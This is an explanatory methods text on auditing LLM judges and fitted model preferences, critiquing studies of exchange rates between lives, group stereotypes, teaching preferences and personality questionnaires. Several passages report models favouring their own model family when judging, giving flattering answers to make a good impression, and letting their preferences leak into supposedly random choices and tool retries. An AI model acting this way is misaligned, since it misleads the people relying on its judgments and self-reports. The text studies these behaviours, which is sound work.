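Judge X nearly always follows the label and the label hardly affects judge Y's choices, yet their rescaled scores are identical. Rescaled scores also depend on which items are in the study. Adding a few terrible texts would increase the standard deviation and shrink the apparent label bias. Rescaled scores are fine for checking whether two judges have the same pattern of preferences, but not for comparing how strong those preferences are.

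### Numbers that can be compared

The simplest number to compare across models is the predicted choice rate on the same pairs, shown in the same format. Wang and colleagues used a version of this to compare 20 models, each of which chose between two tasks and then carried out its choice. They measured preference strength as the average distance of a model's fitted win probabilities from 50%. Using fitted probabilities instead of raw win rates let them remove position effects, which were large in several models. More capable models had stronger preferences by this measure. In the running audit, the three distances are 17, 17 and 31 percentage points, so the average is about 22.

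A choice rate still combines bias and noise. That is no problem for the company, which wants to know how often the label will decide a comparison. It is more of a problem for a researcher who wants to know whether a new model has a stronger authorship bias than an old one or just answers more consistently.

Shared anchor items can help with that. The auditor gives both judges the same two unlabelled texts, one clearly better than the other, and divides each judge's label contrast by the distance that judge puts between the texts. If the anchors are 0.8 apart for the first judge above and 1.6 apart for the second, the ratio is 0.5 for both, because the noise cancels out. This assumes that the two judges see the same difference in quality. If the worse anchor has spelling mistakes and one judge ignores them, that judge will seem more biased than it is. Using several anchors with different kinds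 of faults makes this less likely.

The third option is to express the bias as the quality difference that would offset it. Suppose people grade the texts from 1 to 5, and the judge's score for a text rises by 0.30 per grade when the label stays the same. The bias is then equivalent to 0.89/0.30 = 3.0 grades, so an AI-labelled text must be about three grades better than a human-labelled text to win half of their comparisons. This calculation assumes that the judge's score rises by the same amount with every grade. An auditor should check that assumption before relying on the result, because three grades is most of a five-point scale.

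Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a model from which this ratio follows directly. It sets the judge's hidden score for an answer to

β × (quality according to people) + γ × (the feature)

so the quality that offsets one unit of the feature is γ/β. The same reasoning works with money in place of grades: *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers willingness to pay from a model's choices. Exchange rates between lives, which some audits report, are also ratios of this kind.

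### Intervals for the contrast and for ratios

With a standard error of 0.114, the 95% interval for the audit's contrast runs from 0.67 to 1.12, or from 75% to 87% as a choice rate. This formula needs independent comparisons, and answers about the same texts are not independent. The bootstrap avoids the problem by resampling whole sets of texts:

1. Draw text sets at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original audit. Some sets will appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the answers about a set together.
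2. Refit the whole model, including the position term and any prior.
3. Calculate the contrast.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the contrasts is the interval.

If the conclusion should also hold for other wordings of the prompt, the auditor has to resample wordings too. With only three or four wordings, though, the auditor can't infer much about untested ones by any method.

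Wang and colleagues tested whether language models avoid long tasks more when the work is tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it is creative. For this result, they used a faster method that requires no refitting. They drew 5,000 sets of plausible parameters from the fitted model's normal approximation and calculated the difference in avoidance for each set. The resulting interval doesn't account for any dependence between answers that the fitted model leaves out.

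The interval for a ratio should include the uncertainty in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the value of 0.30 per grade has a standard error of 0.05, independent of the error in the contrast. Dividing the ends of the contrast's interval by 0.30 ignores that standard error and gives 2.2 to 3.7 grades, while including it gives 2.0 to 4.7. A bootstrap interval includes both sources of uncertainty if the auditor recalculates the whole ratio in every resample. If the judge barely responds to quality, the denominator is close to zero and the interval can become infinitely wide. That result is informative because it means that no plausible improvement in quality would reliably offset the label.

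Testing many contrasts makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests 28 independent contrasts and none of the biases is real, there is a 76% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests. For 28 tests, it makes each interval about 1.6 times as wide, so the audit's interval would run from 0.54 to 1.25. Maia Polo and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false and works even if the tests are related.

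Reporting the largest gap is risky for the same reason. If a judge likes 20 nationalities equally and each score has an independent standard error of 0.1, the top and bottom scores will still be about 0.37 apart on average. An auditor who wants to report the gap between the extremes should measure it again with new prompts.

### Estimating several judges and biases together

An auditor with several judges can estimate how sensitive each one is to differences between items. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley-Terry model by multiplying every distance by a sensitivity γₖ for judge k:

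log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The researchers fix the zero by making the item scores add up to zero, and the unit by making the judges' sensitivities multiply to 1. All the judges share the item scores, so in effect every item is an anchor.

In simulations, a model that ignored differences between judges gave 95% intervals that contained the true score less than 95% of the time. The problem grew worse with more data because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. On data from Chatbot Arena with ten LLM judges, a model that accounted for these differences ranked 20 chatbots with a correlation of 0.9955 to the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 when every judge counted equally.

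Xu and colleagues also report that their model gave narrower intervals on this data, with an average width of 0.264 compared with 0.278 for the ordinary model. This doesn't show that its scores were more precise, because the two models' scores are in different units. The scores span 1.31 from the best chatbot to the worst in their model and 1.93 in the ordinary one. As a share of that range, their intervals are wider, at 20% compared with 14%.

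With eight judges, the similar model by Qian and colleagues raised the average rank correlation with human scores on news summaries only from 0.494 to 0.505. Its estimates of each judge's reliability had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely that judge produced circular triads. But if most of the judges favour long answers, the combined scores will favour them too.

Other models estimate the biases themselves. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* fits position, length and favouritism towards a judge's own model family together, using data from MT-Bench. The estimates, in log-odds, were:

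- −0.165 for being shown first. The printed interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076 and so includes zero, although the paper treats the effect as confirmed. A symmetric interval would end at −0.077, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.
- +0.163 for a one-standard-deviation increase in length, with an interval from 0.058 to 0.268.
- +0.411 for belonging to the judge's own family, which would turn an even contest into a 60% win rate. The paper gives no interval for this.

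The last estimate is the least reliable. The paper describes the comparisons as GPT-4's, and if GPT-4 made them all, favouritism towards OpenAI's models would explain its choices just as well as better answers from those models would. Correcting for the three effects reversed the order of about one pair of chatbots in ten.

Maia Polo and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing LLM judges with human ratings. They estimated many differences at once for six judges. On Chatbot Arena, all six gave longer answers less credit than people did, after allowing for the other features. The coefficient was −2.05 for GPT-4.1 nano and −0.54 for GPT-4.1. Each coefficient is on that judge's own scale, so it would have to be divided by the judge's β before the sizes of the two biases could be compared. The researchers did not deliberately vary length, so they describe the coefficients as associations,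 not effects.

### Whether fitted preferences change what models produce

A high score for an item means that the model often chooses it, but does not by itself show that the model would work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for the items they prefer.

In the experiment described in the post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, seven LLMs first chose between outcomes involving countries, religions, animal species and policies, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality from terminal illness. The scores from a Thurstone model, fitted separately for each LLM and each kind of outcome, predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. According to the post, the scores reproduced some disturbing biases found in earlier work, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people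 from Western Europe.

The LLMs then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. The two prompts in each pair differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the text won. One offered an outcome from the top third of that LLM's own ranking, and the other offered an outcome from the bottom third. Three LLM judges compared the two texts in each of the 8,400 pairs, in both orders and without seeing the outcomes. The researchers also ran contests with other changes to the prompt to check that the method could detect a difference in quality.

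| First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring outcome | Low-scoring outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for extra effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of LLM and task, while the plea for effort improved the texts in 25. Even the top of the first interval, 53.6%, corresponds to a distance of only 0.09 on Thurstone's scale, compared with 0.73 for the plea. Larger gaps between the two outcomes' scores didn't reveal an effect either, nor did letting the LLMs reason before writing the essays.

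One objection is that the LLMs may have ignored the sponsor or not believed in it. The harmful outcomes made the texts worse, which is evidence against this, but training to avoid harmful requests could explain that result even if the LLMs did not weigh outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the newest frontier models, and the result covers only one kind of behaviour, the quality of a written text.

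Other behaviour does follow preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five models' preferences among 72 entities by comparing every pair. The scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' advice on where a user should donate. This is not very surprising, because asking where to donate is close to asking which entity the model prefers. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less. When told that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity, two models did slightly better for the ones they preferred, but the difference between the most and least preferred was under one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, though they had too little data to detect a small one.

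*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) found stronger effects. Models were asked to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. How often GPT-5.5 picked an activity correlated at 0.82 with how much it said it liked that activity. Giving it a coin-flip tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. In another test, a payment tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times each model tried to send the money. Three models tried more often for recipients they had rated highly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.62. This may not conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, because retrying a failing tool is a different kind of effort from writing a good essay. The paper also warns against using its tests to rank models, since a low score can come from weaker values or from better control over them.

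Some of the mismatch between choices and behaviour may come from mistakes, since a model that plans badly in a game with several rounds can look selfish. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate preferences together with short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move and occasional random choices. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict what the language models did in three games about sharing resources. Statistical models fitted to play in one game better predicted play in the others. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that preferences inferred from choices described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

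In an audit, "preference" should therefore mean a tendency to choose something in a particular kind of prompt. This definition is enough for the company, because it is worried about the judge's choices. An auditor can say that the judge picks human-labelled texts 81% of the time when the texts are equally good. The auditor would need a separate test to say that the judge values human authors or would work harder for them.

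### What a report should disclose

Readers need the following to check an audit or compare it with another:

- The judge's exact version, its temperature, whether it could reason before answering, and the dates of the runs.
- The full prompts, including the question and the response format. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the way researchers ask can change the gap between the preferences a model states and the choices it makes.
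- Which feature should not count, why it should not count, and how the items keep it separate from quality.
- How many different texts, wordings, orders and repeats there were, and how the auditor chose the pairs.
- What happened to ties, refusals and unusable answers.
- The number of wins for each pair in each order, and the share of items for which the judge picked the same position every time.
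- The statistical model, with its zero, its unit, any prior and any position term.
- The contrast, its predicted choice rate, and the effect of each label compared with no label.
- For a quality equivalent, the value of one grade and its uncertainty.
- How the auditor calculated the intervals, and whether they resampled texts, prompts or single answers.
- Every contrast tested, including those that showed nothing, and any correction for their number.
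- The results of the checks on fit, including the ones that failed.
- The judge's raw answers, so that someone else can refit the scores under different assumptions.

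## What published audits found and how their designs shaped the results

Researchers have fitted versions of Thurstone's model to LLMs' answers about human lives, social groups, teaching and personality. In each case, one design decision explains much of the main result.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues asked whether an LLM's preferences are consistent enough to form a value system. They tested 23 models on their 500 outcomes. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as observations about the world, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and allowed only the answers A and B. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1. They averaged the results over both orders of the options.

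The researchers chose the pairs in rounds. In the first round, they compared every outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others. They fitted Thurstone scores to the results and listed the pairs they had not yet compared. From these they drew a random batch of pairs whose two scores were close and whose outcomes had both appeared in few comparisons. They ran the batch, refitted the scores and repeated the process. The first author later said that they used about 2n log n pairs for n outcomes. If the logarithm is natural, that is roughly 6,200 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

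Larger models' choices fitted a single scale better, and fewer than 1% of the largest models' triads were circular. The paper became better known for what it reported about the value of human lives. For this experiment, each outcome was a number of people from one country being saved from a terminal illness. Every combination of country and number got its own Thurstone score. The researchers then fitted a curve to each country's scores:

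score of saving N people = a ln N + b

Here b is the score of saving one person from that country, and a is how quickly the score rises with the number of people. The researchers left out any curve that fitted poorly. Setting two countries' curves equal shows how many lives in one country match a given number in the other. If both countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

lives in X per life in Y = e^((b_Y − b_X)/a)

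For GPT-4o, the paper gives a rate of roughly 10 American lives to 1 Japanese life.

The exponent is a ratio, so the exchange rate can be high because the model strongly prefers one country to another or because it responds weakly to the number of lives. Suppose saving one person scores 0.69 higher for Japan than for the United States, and the noise of each item is 1.

| | Slope of 0.3 | Slope of 1 |
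|---|---|---|
| One Japanese life chosen over one American life | 69% | 69% |
| Ten lives chosen over one life in the same country | 69% | 95% |
| American lives per Japanese life | 10 | 2 |

The two models in this example have the same preference between countries. The model with the 10 to 1 exchange rate barely responds to the number of people saved, and it would choose to save one person instead of ten almost a third of the time. So a reader also needs the slope to interpret an exchange rate.

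If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake. If the slope is 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y, and one life scores 0.5 higher in Y than in X, then one life in Y is worth 2.7 lives in X. But 100 lives in Y are worth only 108 in X.

Fitting the curves in a separate step adds some noise. A reader who reran the released code found that the fitted scores sometimes ranked a gift of $600,000 above one of $800,000. The first author replied that the amounts were often in the right order when the researchers compared every pair, and that the team had accepted some error to save money. Fitting the curves directly to the choices would avoid some of these mistakes, but it would assume the logarithmic shape instead of testing it.

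### Whether the country preferences hold up

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested what happens when GPT-4o can decline to choose. They used the same 11 countries, compared every pair in both directions, and averaged three trials at a temperature of 1. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle answer for every pair. On a four-point scale without it, the model again favoured some countries over others.

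The forced choice may have turned a trivial lean into a ranking of countries, but it does not create a preference where none exists. If a model has no preference, its answers average to 50% over the two orders, even if it always gives the same letter. Mazeika and colleagues make a similar argument about position effects, which they interpret as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o's forced answers did not average to 50%, so they contain some lean between countries.

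The neutral answers also have more than one explanation. GPT-4o may lean so weakly that "No preference" is the more accurate answer, or it may have learned to declare all lives equal whenever it can. An auditor could help distinguish these explanations by including the neutral option when the numbers of lives are unequal, such as 1 in one country and 100 in another. A model that values all lives equally should choose the 100, so "No preference" would suggest that it was avoiding the question.

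Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their results do not show how large the forced preferences were. The rerun of the original code calculated exchange rates, first with the original prompt and then with a version in which each option stated how many people from one group would be saved and how many from the other would die.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Published | Rerun, original prompt | Rerun, reworded prompt |
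|---|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | About 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | About 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

With the new prompt, GPT-4o still ranked Nigerian lives above Japanese lives and Japanese above American, and it still ranked Muslim lives above atheist lives and atheist above Christian. But the exponent in the exchange-rate formula fell by about 70% for the two countries and 80% for the two religions. The rates alone do not show whether the group had less effect on GPT-4o's choices or the number of people, which the new prompt mentions twice as often, had more.

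The critic's explanation is that the original prompt does not clearly describe a trade-off. A model could read it as a question about which piece of news is better, without assuming that the people in the other option will die. News of a rescue also carries other information. For example, news that an American was cured of malaria might suggest an outbreak in the United States, where the disease is rare. That could make it worse news than a Nigerian's cure, even for someone who values both lives equally.

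The first author gave several replies:

- The researchers had deliberately asked about states of the world, and stating the trade-off describes different states, so the scores should not be expected to match exactly.
- Terminal illness exists everywhere, so hearing about it in a particular country gives no extra information.
- Adding the phrase "who would otherwise die" made little difference to the size of the preferences, and a prompt with that phrase clearly implies a trade-off.

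The critic pointed out that the first and third replies are hard to reconcile, and that, based on the released code, the published country results seemed to come from a version without the phrase. The third reply also doesn't explain why the fully reworded prompt produced much lower rates.

The first author agreed that the models do not have a single set of values that applies in every context. He also reported that letting a model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He said the team would add this result to the paper, but the February 2025 version does not include it, so the size of the change is unclear.

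There is separate evidence that reasoning can change an LLM's preferences. Khan and colleagues had five LLMs judge job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the LLMs for reasons before they rated the letters significantly changed the average preference on three of six cultural dimensions.

Mazeika and colleagues tested their method by translating the prompt into six other languages, altering its punctuation and spelling, rephrasing the question, renaming the options and placing long software logs before the prompt. Scores from these versions correlated highly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. However, a correlation stays the same if every gap between scores shrinks by the same proportion. These tests are good evidence that the order of the outcomes is stable, but they could miss a large change in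 the size of a preference.

The wording of a single item also affects the results. The paper also concludes that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In a smaller test, the critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years of life much more when they went to "you" than when a note explained that "you" meant an AI assistant. It valued them even less when they went to "an AI assistant" with no mention of "you". The model may not have interpreted "you" as referring to an AI, in which case its answers are little evidence of how it values itself.

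### Stereotypes of 98 social groups

In *SCoUT*, Wu, Li and Xue used Thurstone's model to measure stereotypes of 98 social groups, including doctors, CEOs, housekeepers and criminals. They asked LLMs which of two groups was higher in warmth, meaning good intentions and trustworthiness, and which was higher in competence. They ran ten trials per pair, covering both orders, at a temperature of 1. They gave each group its own score and noise level on each dimension.

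The researchers held out some of the pairs and tested whether the scores predicted which group won most of the ten trials. They also tried a prompt that told the model to reason first.

| Model | Competence | Competence, with reasoning | Warmth | Warmth, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 74.7% | 87.8% | 68.8% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 86.9% | 95.8% | 74.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
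| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.4% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 89.5% | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.9% | 97.9% | 93.7% | 94.5% |

According to the abstract, the larger models reach at least 90% accuracy, but DeepSeek-67B scores below 90% on both dimensions without reasoning. The test set probably had 237 pairs, 5% of the 4,753 possible, because every percentage in the table matches a whole number of correct predictions out of 237. The margins of error are about 2 to 6 percentage points, so differences of one or two points between models are too small to interpret.

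Position effects may explain some of the low scores. The accuracy formula counts an even split between two groups as an error, so a model that always picks the first group splits every pair evenly and has zero accuracy. Reasoning may have helped the DeepSeek models by making them less sensitive to order, by improving their judgments, or both. Reporting the share of even splits would help distinguish these explanations.

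With reasoning, five of the six models ranked the groups in much the same order. The comparison excludes DeepSeek-7B, which had the lowest accuracy. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.923 for warmth and 0.969 for competence. This agreement suggests that the scores do not depend on the quirks of one model. However, the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their results are not independent, and they can agree on a stereotype whether or not it is accurate.

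Wu and colleagues argue that comparisons measure stereotypes more finely than ratings do. When an LLM rated each group directly, more than a third of the groups got the same warmth score, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.708. The Thurstone scores had a wider range and a standard deviation of 1. But the researchers had rescaled them to have that standard deviation, as the paper acknowledges, and could have rescaled the ratings the same way.

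| Warmth scores | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation | Range in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratings | −2.00 | 1.67 | 0.708 | 5.2 |
| Thurstone scores | −2.53 | 2.17 | 1 | 4.7 |

On equal terms, the ratings have a wider range than the Thurstone scores. Their ties are a more serious weakness, but a lack of ties does not prove that the Thurstone scores are more precise, because fitted scores can take any value and almost never tie, even when the differences between them are only noise. Each Thurstone score could be based on up to 970 answers, so a fair test would need the same number of answers in each format.

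Two other experiments provide better support for the scores. The stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, predicts admiration for warm, competent groups, contempt for groups low in both qualities, envy for competent but cold groups, and pity for warm but less competent groups. Wu and colleagues sorted the groups into four clusters by their scores and had the model rate how strongly each group evokes these emotions. In every cluster, the predicted emotion had the highest average rating. The ratings used a different question and format from the paired prompt, so that prompt alone does not explain the pattern.

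The researchers also identified parts of Llama 3.3 70B whose activity predicted the scores, and altered that activity while the model wrote reviews of professors. Pushing it towards warmth raised the average score for warm, communal language from 57.5 to 86.7, and pushing it the other way lowered the average to 40.4. Reviews of Hispanic men, however, became warmer in both cases. The scores that this activity predicted therefore seem related to how the model writes, but the experiment measured the effect of changing the model, not how strongly stereotypes affect its normal reviews.

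Some of the items also make "bias" hard to define. The label "criminals" describes conduct, so ranking criminals low in trustworthiness is different from ranking an ethnic group low. The scores measure which qualities the model associates with each group, not whether it treats people unfairly.

### GPT-5.1's preferences about teaching

*How AI Systems Think About Education* examines what kind of teaching GPT-5.1 prefers. A panel of experts in education and related fields drew up 48 principles for AI in education, and 23 experts rated how important each one was. For each principle, the author then wrote one scenario that embodied it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. For example, an AI tutor might let a learner find a pattern in some examples, or it might explain the whole rule before any practice.

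GPT-5.1 compared every pair of the 144 scenarios in German. The author used a prompt close to the one in *Utility Engineering* and ran each pair five times in each order, for a total of 102,960 calls. The model gave the same answer all ten times for 74% of pairs. The highest-scoring scenario was automatically adapting material for people with impaired vision, and the lowest was presenting Western culture as superior.

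Of 10,000 randomly chosen triads, 22 were circular, so 99.78% were consistent. The paper compares this with the 75% expected from random answers and concludes that GPT-5.1 has a highly coherent value system. But random answers are a very weak baseline for these items, because the author wrote a third of the scenarios to be good and a third to be bad.

Suppose a model distinguishes scenarios only by whether they are good, neutral or bad. It always picks the better type and chooses at random between two scenarios of the same type. A triad can then be circular only if all three scenarios are of the same type, because otherwise one of them beats or loses to both of the others. About 10.6% of triads consist of a single type, and a quarter of those would be circular by chance. The model's choices would therefore be consistent in 97.3% of triads, even though it has no preference between any two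 principles.

| Number of equally sized levels | Consistent triads |
|---|---|
| 1 (all answers random) | 75% |
| 3 (good, neutral and bad) | 97.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% |
| 9 | 99.7% |

GPT-5.1 did better than it would have by sorting the scenarios into three levels and guessing within each, so it made some finer distinctions. But the same method with about nine levels would almost match its result. Counting circular triads among only the 48 scenarios that embody a principle would be a better test, because the model would have to choose between different good ways of teaching.

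The fitted scores predicted the winner in 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs (92.79%). This figure includes every pair, and the paper does not describe holding any out, so it does not measure accuracy on unseen pairs. Here too, many of the pairs are easy because they match a good scenario against a bad one.

The paper's figures for how often GPT-5.1 was undecided also conflict. In one part, 9.9% of pairs split evenly, but in another, 82.1% did not, which would leave 17.9%. It is therefore also unclear how the accuracy figure treats even splits.

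According to the paper, GPT-5.1 takes firm positions where experts disagree. Scenarios about emotions had the highest average win rate of any topic (60%), although the experts disagreed most about them. In a follow-up with 17 experts, one wanted AI to give emotional support directly, eight preferred that it recognise stress and refer the learner to a person, and eight thought both could be right.

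The average win rate covers the good, neutral and bad scenarios together, so a topic can have a high average because its bad scenarios are mild. Suppose the good scenarios in two topics win 85% of their comparisons and the neutral ones win 50%. If the bad scenarios win 15% in one topic and 45% in the other, the averages are 50% and 60%, even though the model chooses the good scenarios equally often in both topics. For example, a tutor that ignores a learner's mood may be less objectionable than one that ranks cultures. Comparing only the good scenarios across topics would test the claim more directly.

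These results don't show that GPT-5.1 generally prefers principles that experts dispute. The experts rated how important each principle was, while GPT-5.1 chose between descriptions of what an AI does. In addition, the other topic with no expert consensus on any principle, preparing learners for advanced AI, had the lowest win rate, at 41%.

### Answers meant to make a good impression

People taking a personality questionnaire can choose the answers that make them look good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested whether LLMs do the same and whether a different format would prevent it.

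Nine models played 50 invented characters, each with a known level of five traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. The models answered as honestly as possible in character in one condition and tried to make a very good impression in the other. Each model answered in two formats, rating 60 statements from 1 to 7 or comparing the same statements in 30 pairs. The comparisons also used a seven-point scale, from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

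Each pair was designed so that neither answer would make a model look much better than the other. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 9, and their ratings of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human norms. An optimisation program then paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, such as "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", and "Cut others to pieces" with "Dislike myself". Desirability ratings within a pair differed by at most 0.18 points.

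The scores in this study belong to the characters and not to the statements. Each statement measures one trait, and its value to a character is the character's level of that trait multiplied by how strongly the statement reflects it. The answer to a pair depends on

(value of the right statement − value of the left statement) / √2

together with thresholds for the seven grades. The researchers fitted a comparable model to the single ratings, so that they could estimate the same five traits from both formats.

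They then measured how far each trait moved in the flattering direction when the model tried to impress. The shift was statistically significant for all 45 combinations of model and trait with ratings, but for 4 with matched pairs. The honest and flattering answers were also much closer together with pairs in the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Part of this reduction may have arisen because the researchers divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across characters. An average shift of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a result of 1. If noisier scores double the standard deviation, the same average shift gives 0.5. The comparison scores were probably noisier than the rating scores because they were based on 30 answers per character instead of 60.

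Matching also limits what the pairs can detect. In all 30 pairs, the statements are either both on the favourable side of their traits or both on the unfavourable side. Suppose a model shifts all five traits by the same amount in the favourable direction. If the two statements in a pair reflect their traits equally strongly, their values change equally and the answer stays the same. The format therefore resists flattery, but it would also make a character who really was better in every respect hard to detect.

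Okada and colleagues checked whether the pairs still measured personality by correlating the estimated traits with the characters' true ones. The correlations were often lower than with ratings, but most stayed above 0.5. They tested each trait separately. Correlating the average of all five traits with its true value would show how much information the pairs lost about a character's overall level.

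The ratings involved neither comparison nor matching, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from matching, from comparing, or from the combination. A third format, with graded comparisons of unmatched statements, would have separated these effects.

The study matters for audits of social bias because "No preference" between two nationalities is also a socially desirable answer. Matching is hard to apply to a direct question about whose life to save, because the desirable answer is to refuse to rank the people. An auditor can make the desirable answer less obvious by asking about something else, such as which of two summaries is clearer, and varying the author's nationality.

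### Which conclusions survived a change of design

| Measurement | Change | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of lives, GPT-4o | Prompt states the trade-off | Order of the countries and religions reported | Rates of about 6 to 1 fell below 2 to 1 |
| Value of lives, GPT-4o | Neutral answer allowed | No difference between countries remained | Every country scored the same |
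| Stereotypes of groups | Different models, all with reasoning | Most of the order of the groups | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
| Personality of invented characters | Matched comparisons replace ratings | Much of the difference between characters | Most of the shift towards flattering answers |

The order of items was more stable across prompts than the distances between them, partly because a gap can shrink by 80% without changing which item is ahead. A new prompt is therefore less likely to overturn an audit that reports only an order than one that reports an exchange rate, such as 10 lives for 1.

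The tests also differ in how much they changed. Stating the trade-off and adding a neutral answer altered the question itself. Wu and colleagues compared several LLMs on the same question, which shows that a result is not peculiar to one model but does not show that it would hold with a new prompt. *How AI Systems Think About Education* covers one model, one language and one question, so it does not yet show which of its results depend on the design. Both tests of the country preferences used GPT-4o, so they do not show how newer models value lives.
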